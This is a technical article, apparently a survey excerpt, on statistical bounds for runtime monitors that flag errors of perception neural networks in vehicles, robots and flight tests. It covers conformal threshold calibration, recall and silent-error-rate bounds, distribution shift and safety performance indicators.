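*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the monitor catches all of 59 errors, the engineers can claim a recall of at least 95%. A claim of 99% requires 299 errors with no misses. With one miss, the 95% claim requires 93 errors, and with two it requires 124. If misses are common, the engineers can use the same exact binomial method as for the silent error rate. In the reconstructed counts, the digit monitor of Cheng and colleagues caught 82 of 119 errors at γ = 0. This observed recall of 69% supports a claim of at least 61%.

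The sample consists of the network's errors, so the more accurate the network, the more images engineers must label to collect it. The digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of the images, so they would have to label about 5,000 random images to find 59 errors and about 25,000 to find 299. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 59 errors would take about 59,000 images.

The errors must also be a random sample of all the errors the network makes. Labelling only the flagged images doesn't work here either, because any monitor would then have an observed recall of 100%.

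### Setting the threshold from errors

Many monitors compute a score, such as the distance of the activations from the nearest class centre, and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from the ranks of scores on held-out cases, which bounds a chosen error probability even for a small sample. Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023). They calibrated only on unsafe situations, because only those can lead to a miss. For a perception monitor, the corresponding cases are the network's wrong predictions.

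Let ε (epsilon) be the highest acceptable miss rate. The engineers proceed as follows:

1. They collect *n* errors that they did not use to build the monitor, and compute the monitor's score for each.
2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. They compute *k* = ε(*n* + 1), rounded down to a whole number.
4. They set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm on any input with a score at or above it.

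With 119 errors and a target of 5%, ε(*n* + 1) is 0.05 × 120 = 6, so the threshold is the sixth-smallest score. Five of the 119 errors have scores below it.

The method assumes that a new error in operation is exchangeable with the 119 calibration errors, meaning that shuffling all 120 would not change their joint distribution. If no two scores are equal, the new error's score is then equally likely to take any of the 120 places in the sorted list. The monitor misses the new error if its score is below the sixth-smallest calibration score, which happens when it takes one of the six lowest places. The probability of a miss is therefore 6/120, or 5%. In general, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most ε because *k* is rounded down.

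*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) uses this rule. Luo and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound, ε + 1/(*n* + 1), and compensate by aiming for a lower ε. With 119 errors and a target of 5%, they use the fifth-smallest score instead of the sixth.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, the score or the shape of the distribution. It also doesn't depend on how often errors occur, because it doesn't use correct predictions. Engineers can therefore collect errors deliberately, for example by driving more in difficult weather, as long as the mix of errors they collect matches the mix in operation.

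The lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee without raising an alarm on every input is 1/(*n* + 1), at *k* = 1. With 119 errors, that is 0.83%. A target of 5% requires at least 19 errors, and 1% requires at least 99. Luo and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do much better. With 19 errors and a target of 1%, such a rule must raise an alarm on at least 80% of the safe cases.

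### Equal scores in a pattern monitor

*Supporting a SOTIF Safety Argument by Activation Pattern Monitoring with Statistical Guarantees* (Ehlers, Kamdoum Deameni and Maslov, 2025) is about combining on-off patterns with statistical guarantees. One difficulty with using conformal calibration to combine them is that the score may have only a few possible values. This happens in the digit monitor of Cheng and colleagues, where the natural score is the number of bits that differ between the new pattern and the nearest recorded one.

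In the reconstructed counts, 37 of the 119 errors had a pattern that was already on record, so they score 0. The threshold for a 5% miss rate is the sixth-smallest error score, which is also 0. Since every image scores at least 0, the monitor would raise an alarm on all 10,000 images. The threshold rises to 1 only when *k* reaches 38, where the guaranteed miss rate is 38/120, or about 32%.

Luo and colleagues break ties between scores by drawing a random number. For the digit monitor, their method with ε = 5% would stay silent on 6 in 38 of the images with a recorded pattern, chosen at random, and raise an alarm on the rest. The miss rate would be the guaranteed 5%, but the monitor would raise an alarm on about 85% of all images. Most of these alarms would come from the random draw, regardless of what the image shows. A finer score, such as a distance computed from the sizes of the activations,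 would avoid most ties, but it would reduce the alarms only if it separated those 37 errors from the thousands of correct predictions with recorded patterns.

### An average over calibration sets

The 5% in the proof is an average over both the random set of errors the engineers collect for calibration and the random error the network makes next. Once the engineers have collected those errors and chosen the threshold, the monitor has a fixed miss rate, which may be higher or lower than 5%.

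Mathematicians know how this rate varies from one calibration set to another. For continuous scores and independent errors, the true miss rate at the *k*-th smallest score follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. It exceeds a limit *x* exactly when fewer than *k* of the *n* calibration errors come from the lowest-scoring share *x* of all errors, so

P(true miss rate > *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *x*^*i* · (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

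For 119 calibration errors and a limit of 5%, the formula gives these values:

| *k* | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0% | 45% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With *k* = 6, almost half of all calibration sets produce a monitor that misses more than 5% of errors, and one in twenty produces one that misses more than about 8.6%. To state in a safety case with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, engineers have to use *k* = 2. This lowers the threshold from the sixth-smallest score to the second-smallest, so the monitor will raise more false alarms. Sandireddy names a published method for giving this kind of guarantee, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, and notes that it needs more data.

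The same sum gives the exact binomial bound for a finished monitor with *k* − 1 misses. Choosing the threshold this way therefore requires no extra errors, as long as the engineers fix the score and *k* before they look at the calibration errors. If they try several scores and keep the best, they need fresh errors or a correction, as they do when they compare several values of γ.

Luo and colleagues ask whether 30 dangerous situations are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. They answer no for a finished monitor, which is right because catching all 30 supports only a miss rate of at most 9.5% at 95% confidence. With their conformal method the answer is yes, because for 30 situations *k* is 1 and the average miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%. But the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The same 30 situations are enough only because the conformal guarantee is a weaker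 claim, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a different type of guarantee.

The paper overstates how many unsafe examples the stronger guarantee needs. According to its comparison, conformal calibration needs a number proportional to 1/ε, while a high-confidence guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/ε². Its formula for the latter, ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong claim, gives 600 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose when misses are rare. The exact calculation gives 59, about three times the 19 needed for the average guarantee. For a 1% miss rate, the numbers are 299 and 99. The difference is small enough that there is little reason to settle for the average guarantee in a safety case.

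The difference matters most for a fleet. If a manufacturer installs the same monitor in 100,000 cars, all of them use one threshold from one calibration set. If that threshold is unlucky, every car misses too many errors, and no other calibration set is in use to balance it out. The average would be more meaningful for a company with many different products, each calibrated on its own errors. Luo and colleagues point out that correlated misses matter little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but a fleet operator could see many misses at the same time.

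### Recall bounds in experiments

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. An existing network predicts where nearby traffic will go, and the score is the predicted distance, adjusted so that vehicles along the car's direction of travel count as closer than those to the side. The recordings came from Boston and Singapore. Because moments from the same scene resemble each other, the researchers used only one trajectory per scene. They randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times.

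With only 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the system raised an alarm in well under 1% of the safe situations. Results were similar on a second, larger collection of recordings, where the miss rate for a 4% target had a variance of 0.0019 across the 100 divisions. That is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the target itself, although Luo and colleagues present the variance as evidence that the rates cluster around the target. Some of this spread comes from the small number of unsafe situations in each test set, so the true miss rates varied less than this. A single division of the data could still have given a result far from 4%.

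The second test used a robot arm that picks up objects. A network predicts the probability that a grasp will succeed, and the system raises an alarm if this probability is too low. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised an alarm on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failed grasps and raised an alarm on 4% of the successful ones.

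Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's prediction with random numbers between 0 and 1. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. The proof guarantees the bound for any score, because calibrating a useless score produces a threshold that almost every input reaches. A recall of 95% is therefore no evidence that activations contain information about errors. A safety case has to give the alarm rate alongside the recall bound.

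Even a good score becomes expensive when the target is strict. Sandireddy calibrated two publicly available networks that look for fire and smoke in camera images. Here the score is the network's own confidence that it has found something, and a miss is a fire or smoke image on which it raises no alarm. With a common fixed threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of these images and the other missed 8.4%, so the same threshold meant quite different things for the two. Calibration brought both close to the target. The false alarm rate is the share of images without fire or smoke that raise an alarm:

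| Target miss rate | False alarms, first network | False alarms, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The last step is steep because some fires scored 0.00. The network detected nothing in those images, so any threshold low enough to catch them also catches every other image. The same limit applies to activation monitors when a wrong prediction has activations typical of correct ones. Calibration can lower the threshold until the monitor catches that error, but the monitor will then also raise an alarm on the correct predictions.

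### Bounds on false alarms

Several recent monitors for robots also have a conformal guarantee, but for a different rate. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) monitor networks that learned tasks such as stacking blocks from human demonstrations. One of their two scores measures how unfamiliar the network's internal representation of the camera image is, which makes it close to an activation monitor. The other estimates the entropy of the actions the network proposes. This entropy is low when the proposals fall into a few clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high when they follow no clear pattern. The monitor raises an alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds.

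Römer and colleagues set the thresholds from successful runs only, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. By the same argument about ranks, a new successful run then has at most a chosen probability δ of raising an alarm. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about recall, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it. They note that the result concerns the ability to recognise successes, and that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

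Their measured recall depended heavily on the type of threshold. They averaged each result over ten values of δ from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Does the guarantee apply? | Recall | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that follows the usual course of a run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Set separately for each moment | No | 91% | 35% |

The threshold with by far the best recall lacks the guarantee, because it limits the probability of a false alarm only at each moment, and these probabilities add up over a whole run. Even the two types with the guarantee had false-alarm rates above 10%, the highest δ. A likely reason is that the tests included successful runs with changed objects or starting positions, while the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train one of the scores and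 for calibration, although their proof requires separate data.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitor robots that follow written instructions. A small network reads the internal values from which the robot's model produces its actions, and scores how likely the run is to fail. They too set the threshold from successful runs, so the guarantee again limits only false alarms. Unlike Römer and colleagues, they have recordings of failed runs, which they use to train the small network. One of the robot models they tested succeeded in only 51% of runs on one benchmark, so there were many failures. They could also have bounded the miss rate by holding back some of the failed runs for calibration.

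The same distinction applies to any activation monitor whose threshold lets 95% of familiar or correctly classified inputs pass. This threshold limits alarms on those inputs to 5%. The monitor may catch nearly all errors or nearly none, and only a test on errors can show which.

Römer and colleagues give two reasons for working without examples of failure: causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and a robot can fail in too many ways for any collection to cover. Collecting failures in simulation avoids the danger, as a monitor for test pilots shows.

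### A flight-test monitor that bounds misses

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose properties engineers know only approximately. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor that tells the pilot when to abort. In their example, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The monitor has to raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds before that, so that the pilot has time to react, and a later alarm counts as a miss.

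The researchers simulated the manoeuvre again and again, each time with randomly chosen aircraft properties, until they had 50 unsafe flights. From each of these they took the measurements at 0.25 seconds before the limit. The monitor then works in three steps:

1. A linear formula uses the last three sets of measurements, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the state of the aircraft 0.25 seconds ahead.
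2. The monitor compares the predicted state with the states predicted in the simulated flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold, which conformal calibration on the 50 unsafe flights sets for a chosen miss rate.

Low scores indicate danger here, so the threshold comes from the upper end of the sorted list. For a target of 5%, it is the second-highest of the 50 scores. The lowest nonzero target possible with 50 flights is 1/51, or about 2%.

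Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested the resulting monitors on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate was below the target throughout the range they tried. The monitor also stayed silent on most safe flights, and did so more reliably than versions that skipped the prediction step or used only the current sideways acceleration. A simpler version that applied conformal calibration directly to the predicted sideways acceleration did even better, but it is possible only because the safety limit in this example is a single known number.

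The bound applies only to aircraft drawn from the same range of properties as the simulated ones, and it is again an average over calibration sets. It is still the kind of statement a safety case needs about a barrier: if a flight is about to become unsafe, the monitor will probably raise an alarm in time. To apply the design to perception, engineers would replace the unsafe flights with wrong predictions, which a simulator can identify because it contains the true positions of all objects.

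The objection about unforeseen failures remains. Feldman and colleagues can randomise an aircraft's properties because they know which ones are uncertain and roughly by how much. Nobody has a comparable list of what may appear in front of a car. A recall bound applies to the mix of errors in the calibration set. The next section covers what happens when that mix changes or when successive camera images are not exchangeable.

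### What a recall bound leaves open

A bound on recall doesn't bound the silent error rate, which also depends on how often the network is wrong. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 95% and raises an alarm on 30% of inputs. If the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, the silent error rate is 0.01 × 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07%. If it is wrong on 20%, which is roughly the error rate of Dario and colleagues' runway network, the silent error rate is about 1.4%. The same recall bound holds in both cases, but the planner in the motorway example would receive 20 times as many wrong outputs without an alarm in the second.

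Recall can also vary between kinds of errors. Suppose a tenth of a network's errors happen at night. If the monitor catches 99% of the daytime errors and 59% of those at night, its overall recall is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59, or 95%. A bound of 95% on overall recall would be correct even though the monitor misses 41% of the errors at night.

Sandireddy measured a milder case of this. With an overall target of 95%, the two networks detected more than 99% of the images showing both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those showing smoke alone. High recall on the easy images offset lower recall on the difficult ones. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so recall was lowest for the images where early warning matters most.

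Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues already do this when they treat unsafe situations as a separate group. Engineers can split the data further by daylight or weather, but each group needs at least 19 errors for an average miss rate of 5%, or 59 for the same rate at 95% confidence. If a tenth of all errors happen at night, a random sample would need about 590 errors to include 59 from the night. Deliberately collecting data at night takes less driving, and it doesn't harm the guarantee, because the night threshold depends only on night errors. Engineers have to choose the groups in advance, and the method gives no guarantee for a group they didn't think of.

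Recall also doesn't account for the severity of errors. If the motorway contract defines an error as any gap that is wrong by more than two metres, an error of 2.1 metres and one of 20 metres contribute equally to recall. A monitor could catch nearly all the small errors and miss many of the large ones. Engineers can guard against this by calibrating only on errors large enough to cause a collision, although these are the rarest and hardest to collect.

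### A guarantee for each box

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose applying statistics to the familiar region itself. They doubt that a network alone can be reliable enough for a provable guarantee, but think that a network with a monitor might be. Their monitor, which resembles the resolution boxes of Wu and colleagues, accepts predictions that fall in "positive" boxes, built from correct predictions, and rejects those that fall in "negative" boxes, built from wrong ones.

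Their guarantee has two levels:

- For each box *b*, the engineers show with confidence 1 − δ_b that the box's verdict is wrong for at most a share ε_b of the inputs that fall in it. For a positive box, this limits how often the network errs there.
- For all the boxes together, the engineers estimate how likely a future input is to fall in one of them, and so how often the monitor can give a verdict at all.

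Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work, but part of this is simple for the silent error rate. If the monitor raises an alarm for every input outside the positive boxes, and the error rate in every positive box is at most ε, then the silent error rate is also at most ε, no matter how future inputs spread over the boxes. The second level determines how often the monitor will be silent, which matters for availability.

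For the first level, Bensalem and colleagues suggest using the known points that fall within a box as data. If the engineers built the box from these same points, the calculation is circular. They draw a positive box around correct predictions, so it may contain no known errors simply because of how they selected the points. A valid bound requires enough new labelled inputs in every box.

Engineers need 299 new error-free inputs in a single box to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most 1%. For such bounds on 100 positive boxes to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each box needs 757 error-free inputs, or 75,700 in total. A single bound on the pooled silent error rate needs only 299. The extra labels let engineers learn which boxes are unreliable, and the per-box bounds still hold if the boxes' frequencies change, provided that the distribution of inputs within each box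 stays the same.

Box-by-box bounds also don't bound recall. The digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues is wrong on 1.19% of images without a monitor. A guarantee of at most 1% error in every positive box would therefore be only slightly better than the network's own error rate, and a monitor could satisfy it while missing most of the errors.

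## Do the measured rates hold in operation?

The rates and bounds so far come from labelled images, and they apply on the road only if the images there are similar. Engineers install an activation monitor because they doubt this. Otherwise, they could rely largely on the network's own test accuracy. But the same doubt applies equally to the monitor's recall and silent error rate, because all three figures come from the same kind of test.

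### How operation can differ from the tests

The simplest difference is a changed mix of familiar inputs. Take the invented network from earlier, with a silent error rate of 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night, and suppose that its monitor raises an alarm on 5% of images in both conditions. The engineers test it in summer, when 10% of the images come from the night. In winter the share is 30%:

| | Summer test | Winter operation |
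|---|---|---|
| Images | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Alarms | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Silent images by day | 34,200 | 26,600 |
| Silent images at night | 3,800 | 11,400 |
| Silent errors | 380 | 760 |
| Silent error rate | 1% | 2% |

The alarm rate stays constant while the silent error rate doubles. The monitor works as designed, since the training data include night images and their activations belong in the familiar region.

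Real detectors' performance varies this much or more between conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on street scenes. It detected 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd et al. propose estimating the rate separately for each situation and weighting each estimate by how often the situation occurs in operation. For winter in the table, this gives 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5.5% = 2%, so engineers can update the pooled rate without new labels.

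This works only if the error rate within each situation stays the same and the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that errors may cluster in conditions narrower than their categories, such as dark clothing at night. Their method also gives old and new observations equal weight, so it may react slowly when performance declines. With only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in fog would run from about 8% to 45%, even if the detections were independent.

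Operation can also bring new inputs that trigger alarms. These cause no undetected errors, but they reduce the system's availability. Dario and colleagues accept that their runway system rejects most degraded images because they assume such images are rare in practice. That assumption would be wrong at an airport with fog every morning.

A change is most dangerous when it doesn't show in the monitored activations. Suppose a car's camera slips in its mount and points slightly too high. The car ahead appears lower in the image, and a network that infers distance partly from this position will report too small a gap. Each image still looks like an ordinary picture of a closer car, so nothing in it would trigger an alarm.

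### What unlabelled data can't settle

An invented example shows why engineers can't in general work out the new error rate from unlabelled images, however many the fleet produces.

Engineers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images, half of which show a pedestrian. In 400 of these the pedestrian is plainly visible. The other 100 look just like the 500 images without a pedestrian, because all 600 are dark. The network reports a pedestrian only in the 400 clear images, so it makes 100 errors. In operation, the log shows 600 clear images and 400 dark ones in every 1,000, and the monitor is silent on all of them. At least two explanations fit:

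- Dark images have become rarer, but one in six still hides a pedestrian. The network makes about 67 errors. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each answer for a given input doesn't.
- More people are about, and one in five is still hard to see. There are now 750 pedestrians, 150 of them in dark images, so the network makes 150 errors. This is a label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but not in appearance.

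The logs are identical in both cases, but the error rate falls from 10% to 6.7% in one and rises to 15% in the other. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples without assumptions about the kind of distribution shift.

Conformal thresholds have the same limitation. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a list of plausible classes, with a separate threshold for each class. If the shift can be of any kind, even unlimited unlabelled data don't determine the right thresholds. A labelled sample from operation does allow engineers to estimate them. For *K* classes, a permitted error rate α in each class and a permitted chance δ that any threshold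 is wrong, their procedure gives a finite threshold only if each class has at least

ln(δ / 2*K*) / ln(1 − α)

labelled cases. With α and δ both at 5%, that is 117 cases per class for ten digits and 146 for the 43 classes of traffic signs. Fewer labels can be enough if engineers know how operation differs from the tests, for example that only the class frequencies have changed. A safety case that relies on such knowledge has to argue for it.

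### Alarm frequency as evidence of drift

Engineers can still use the monitor's log to detect changes. If a monitor raised an alarm on 5% of test images and now does so on 12% of images over many separate drives, the increase is probably due to a change in the inputs or the equipment rather than chance, and the engineers have good reason to label new images.

Whether the change is harmful is a separate question. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to answer it by training a second model to estimate the first model's errors and tracking how often the estimate exceeds a threshold. Their proof needs an assumption, which in the terms used here is that alarms on correct predictions don't become more common than they were in the tests. The argument then takes one line:

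P(error) ≥ P(error and alarm) = alarm rate − P(correct and alarm)

In the first section's invented test of 1,000 images, 3% of images had a correct prediction and an alarm. If that share hasn't risen and the alarm rate is now 12%, the network must be wrong on at least 9% of images, up from 4%.

Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption roughly held in their experiments on tabular data such as house prices and bicycle rentals. It is much less plausible for a monitor that reacts to novelty, because such a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs even when the network's predictions are correct. In the runway experiment, the monitor of image properties rejected 15.0% of correct predictions on ordinary images and 78.6% of all images in medium fog. The formula therefore implies that the network was wrong on at least 63.6% of the foggy images, but it was wrong on only 26.1%.

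A steady alarm rate is even weaker evidence, and engineers can't use it to argue that accuracy is unchanged. In the day and night example, the rate stayed at 5% while silent errors doubled, and the tilted camera might not change it either. Two real changes can also cancel out, for example if alarms fall because roadworks end and rise because a new type of lorry appears.

Repeated checks make a false warning more likely. If engineers test for a rise every week and accept a 5% chance of a false warning each time, the chance of at least one false warning in a year of independent tests is 93%. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the probability of a false warning over the whole period. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops a sequential test that tracks the actual error rate using some true labels, which may arrive late. The test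 remains valid while the inputs keep drifting. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that also limits false warnings and is designed to keep the average delay before detection short.

### Reshaping the test set

The monitor's activations contain more information than its alarms. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, use them to make an old test set resemble current operation. They start from the observation that a safety measure can change even if every new input is in-distribution, as in the winter example. Their method has four steps:

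1. In operation, the vehicle counts how often each monitored neuron's activation falls into each of several ranges, or bins. It stores only these counts, so no images need to leave the vehicle.
2. The engineers make the same counts for the labelled test set.
3. They search for the smallest group of test images to remove so that the two sets of counts match. For every neuron *i* and bin *j*, the share of operating images in the bin and the share of remaining test images may differ by at most a tolerance ε.
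4. They recompute the error rate, or another safety measure, on the remaining test images.

The third step is hard because removing an image changes the counts of every neuron at once. Cheng and colleagues solve it as an integer program, with one yes-or-no variable for each image that may be removed. In a preliminary study with MNIST digits, they used 20 neurons, a tolerance of one percentage point and up to 20,000 removable images. The solver usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. They had deliberately given the test set too many sevens, eights and nines, and in most runs reshaping brought its mix of digits closer to that of the 5,300 "operating" images.

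That result is encouraging, but it concerns the mix of classes. The study didn't compare the recomputed error rate with the true one.

The method assumes that the monitored neurons adequately reflect the distribution of inputs. For the recomputed error rate to be right, operating images must also be as likely to cause errors as test images with the same activations. In the pedestrian example, reshaping would keep all 400 clear test images and about 267 dark ones, which gives an error rate of 6.7%. That rate is correct if dark images have become rarer, but if there are more pedestrians instead, the true rate is 15%, and the reshaped test set does not reveal this.

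Matching each neuron separately can also miss new combinations. Suppose two neurons are each on in half of the images, always together in the tests but never together in operation. Their separate counts match, although every pattern in operation is new. A pattern monitor could detect this, so engineers should use one alongside the matching method. The method only removes images, so it can't supply test cases for a condition that the test set lacks.

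### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep checking their safety case after release. They do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is linked to a particular claim in the safety case.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a violated SPI means its claim is false, but that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. A good SPI record therefore supports a claim in much the same limited way as a monitor's silence supports a prediction.

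Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators are meant to warn of them beforehand. The standard doesn't allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. The alarm rate is a natural leading indicator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats frequent activation of a safety filter as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, even if no single activation is a failure. But an alarm-rate SPI mainly checks the claim that operating conditions still resemble the test conditions. Checking the claim that silent predictions are usually correct requires an SPI that counts silent errors.

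Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of silent predictions are wrong, and engineers label 300 randomly chosen silent images each month. They could set the SPI's threshold at seven errors, because a network with a true rate of 1% would reach it in only about 3% of months. If the rate doubled to 2%, as in the winter example, the count would reach the threshold in only about 40% of months. A month with three errors would pass, but by the exact binomial method it would support only the claim that the silent error rate is at most about 2.6%, so a pass lets the 1% claim stand without proving it again.

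Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators for the SPIs themselves. One counts vehicle-level losses that occurred without any violation further down in the safety case. For a monitor, an example would be a collision after a silent error while the alarm rate was normal. Such a case shows a gap in the set of SPIs.

An SPI also needs a planned response. Ratiu and colleagues list lowering speeds, restricting where the vehicles may drive and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the measurements to revise the risk assessment itself, with an aircraft that taxis autonomously as their example. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that require a safety case, along with continuous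 monitoring and reporting in service.

### From frames to hours

Even if operation matches the tests perfectly, an error rate per frame doesn't determine the risk of a drive. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames. Suppose the joint rate of error and silence is one in 10,000. The union bound limits the probability of at least one silent error in an hour by adding up the probabilities for all frames, and it holds however the frames depend on one another:

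P(at least one silent error) ≤ 36,000 × 1/10,000 = 3.6

Every probability is at most 1, so this bound says nothing.

The probability of at least one silent error in an hour depends on how the errors cluster. If frames were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,000, or about 97%. If silent errors instead came in bursts of 360 frames, an average of one burst every 100 hours would give the same rate per frame, but the probability for a given hour would be about 1%. The two cases need different safety arguments, because the independent errors are frequent but last a tenth of a second, which a planner can probably filter out, while the bursts are rare but last 36 seconds.

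To get from the union bound to a 1% risk per hour, engineers would have to show a joint rate of at most one in 3.6 million frames. By the rule of three, that takes about 10.8 million independent frames without a silent error, or 300 hours of driving. If they count hours instead of frames, they still need about 300 hours without a silent error, but the frames within an hour may depend on one another in any way. Only the hours must be independent, so they should come from different drives, places and weather.

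*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly calls for deployment evaluations of robots to restart the robot independently for each run, set thresholds on separate data, and measure misses, false alarms, and how much usable time each warning leaves.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can also choose the threshold using whole runs as the unit. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks whether a situation shown in a reference image is present, such as "the car has reached the goal". An encoder network turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. The monitor reports the situation if the distance between the frame's embedding and the reference image's embedding is at most the threshold ε. A temporal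 logic then combines these reports into statements about order and time, such as "first grasp the object, then place it".

To set ε for a permitted failure probability α, they take *n* calibration runs in which they know the true state at every moment. In each run they record the largest distance among the frames in which the situation is really present, since a smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames. They sort the *n* recorded distances and set ε to the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

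The recall theorem states that if the calibration runs and a new run are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α the monitor recognises *every* frame of the new run in which the situation is present. The proof uses the same rank argument as ordinary conformal calibration, applied to one number per run. With 40 runs and α = 10%, *k* is 37, and the hardest frame of a new run has a probability of at least 37/41, or 90.2%, of falling within the threshold.

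Each run counts as one data point, however many frames it contains. The guarantee allows one run in ten to contain a miss, and it doesn't limit how many frames the monitor misses in that run. Like other conformal guarantees, it is also an average over calibration sets. With 40 independent calibration runs, there is about a 42% chance that the true failure probability exceeds 10%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 runs of a simple simulated car, using 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. They compared the conformal threshold with the one that gave the best F1 score. For reaching a goal, switching to the conformal threshold raised frame recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, for a zone the car should avoid, and from 0.999 to 0.883 for grasping an object with a simulated robot arm. Recall can fall because the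 conformal threshold is set to reach a chosen level, which the F1 threshold may already exceed. These figures are shares of frames, so they don't directly test the theorem, which concerns the share of runs without any miss.

On recordings of a real robot, the monitor detected every frame in which the gripper had released an object, but only 16% of its detections were correct. An open gripper looks much the same before picking up an object as it does after releasing one.

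The theorem concerns the presence of a chosen situation, whereas a safety case depends on alarms for wrong predictions. Engineers could adapt the method by collecting runs that contain errors and recording the lowest monitor score among the wrong frames of each run. If they set the threshold from these scores, the monitor would, with the chosen probability, raise an alarm on every wrong frame of a new run with errors. This requirement is strict. One ordinary-looking error can lower the score for a whole run, so the resulting threshold may cause many false alarms. A more practical version would require at least one alarm in the first half-second of each error. The score for an error would then be the highest score in its first five frames, and the score for a run would be the lowest of its error scores.

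Whole-run calibration accounts for dependence between frames but not for drift. If all the calibration runs took place in summer, a winter run isn't exchangeable with them.

### Field data that would renew the claim

To show that a silent error rate still holds, engineers need a new random sample of labelled silent inputs from current operation. A simple way to collect one is to save each silent frame with the same small probability. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they produce 36 million frames. Saving one in 36,000 yields about 1,000 images a day, or 30,000 a month, with about 260 cars contributing two or more images on a given day. If the images were independent and labelling revealed no errors, a month's images would support a claim that the monitor misses an error in at most about one silent frame in 10,000. The real evidence is somewhat weaker, because images from the same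 drive can resemble each other, and storms and software faults can affect many cars at once.

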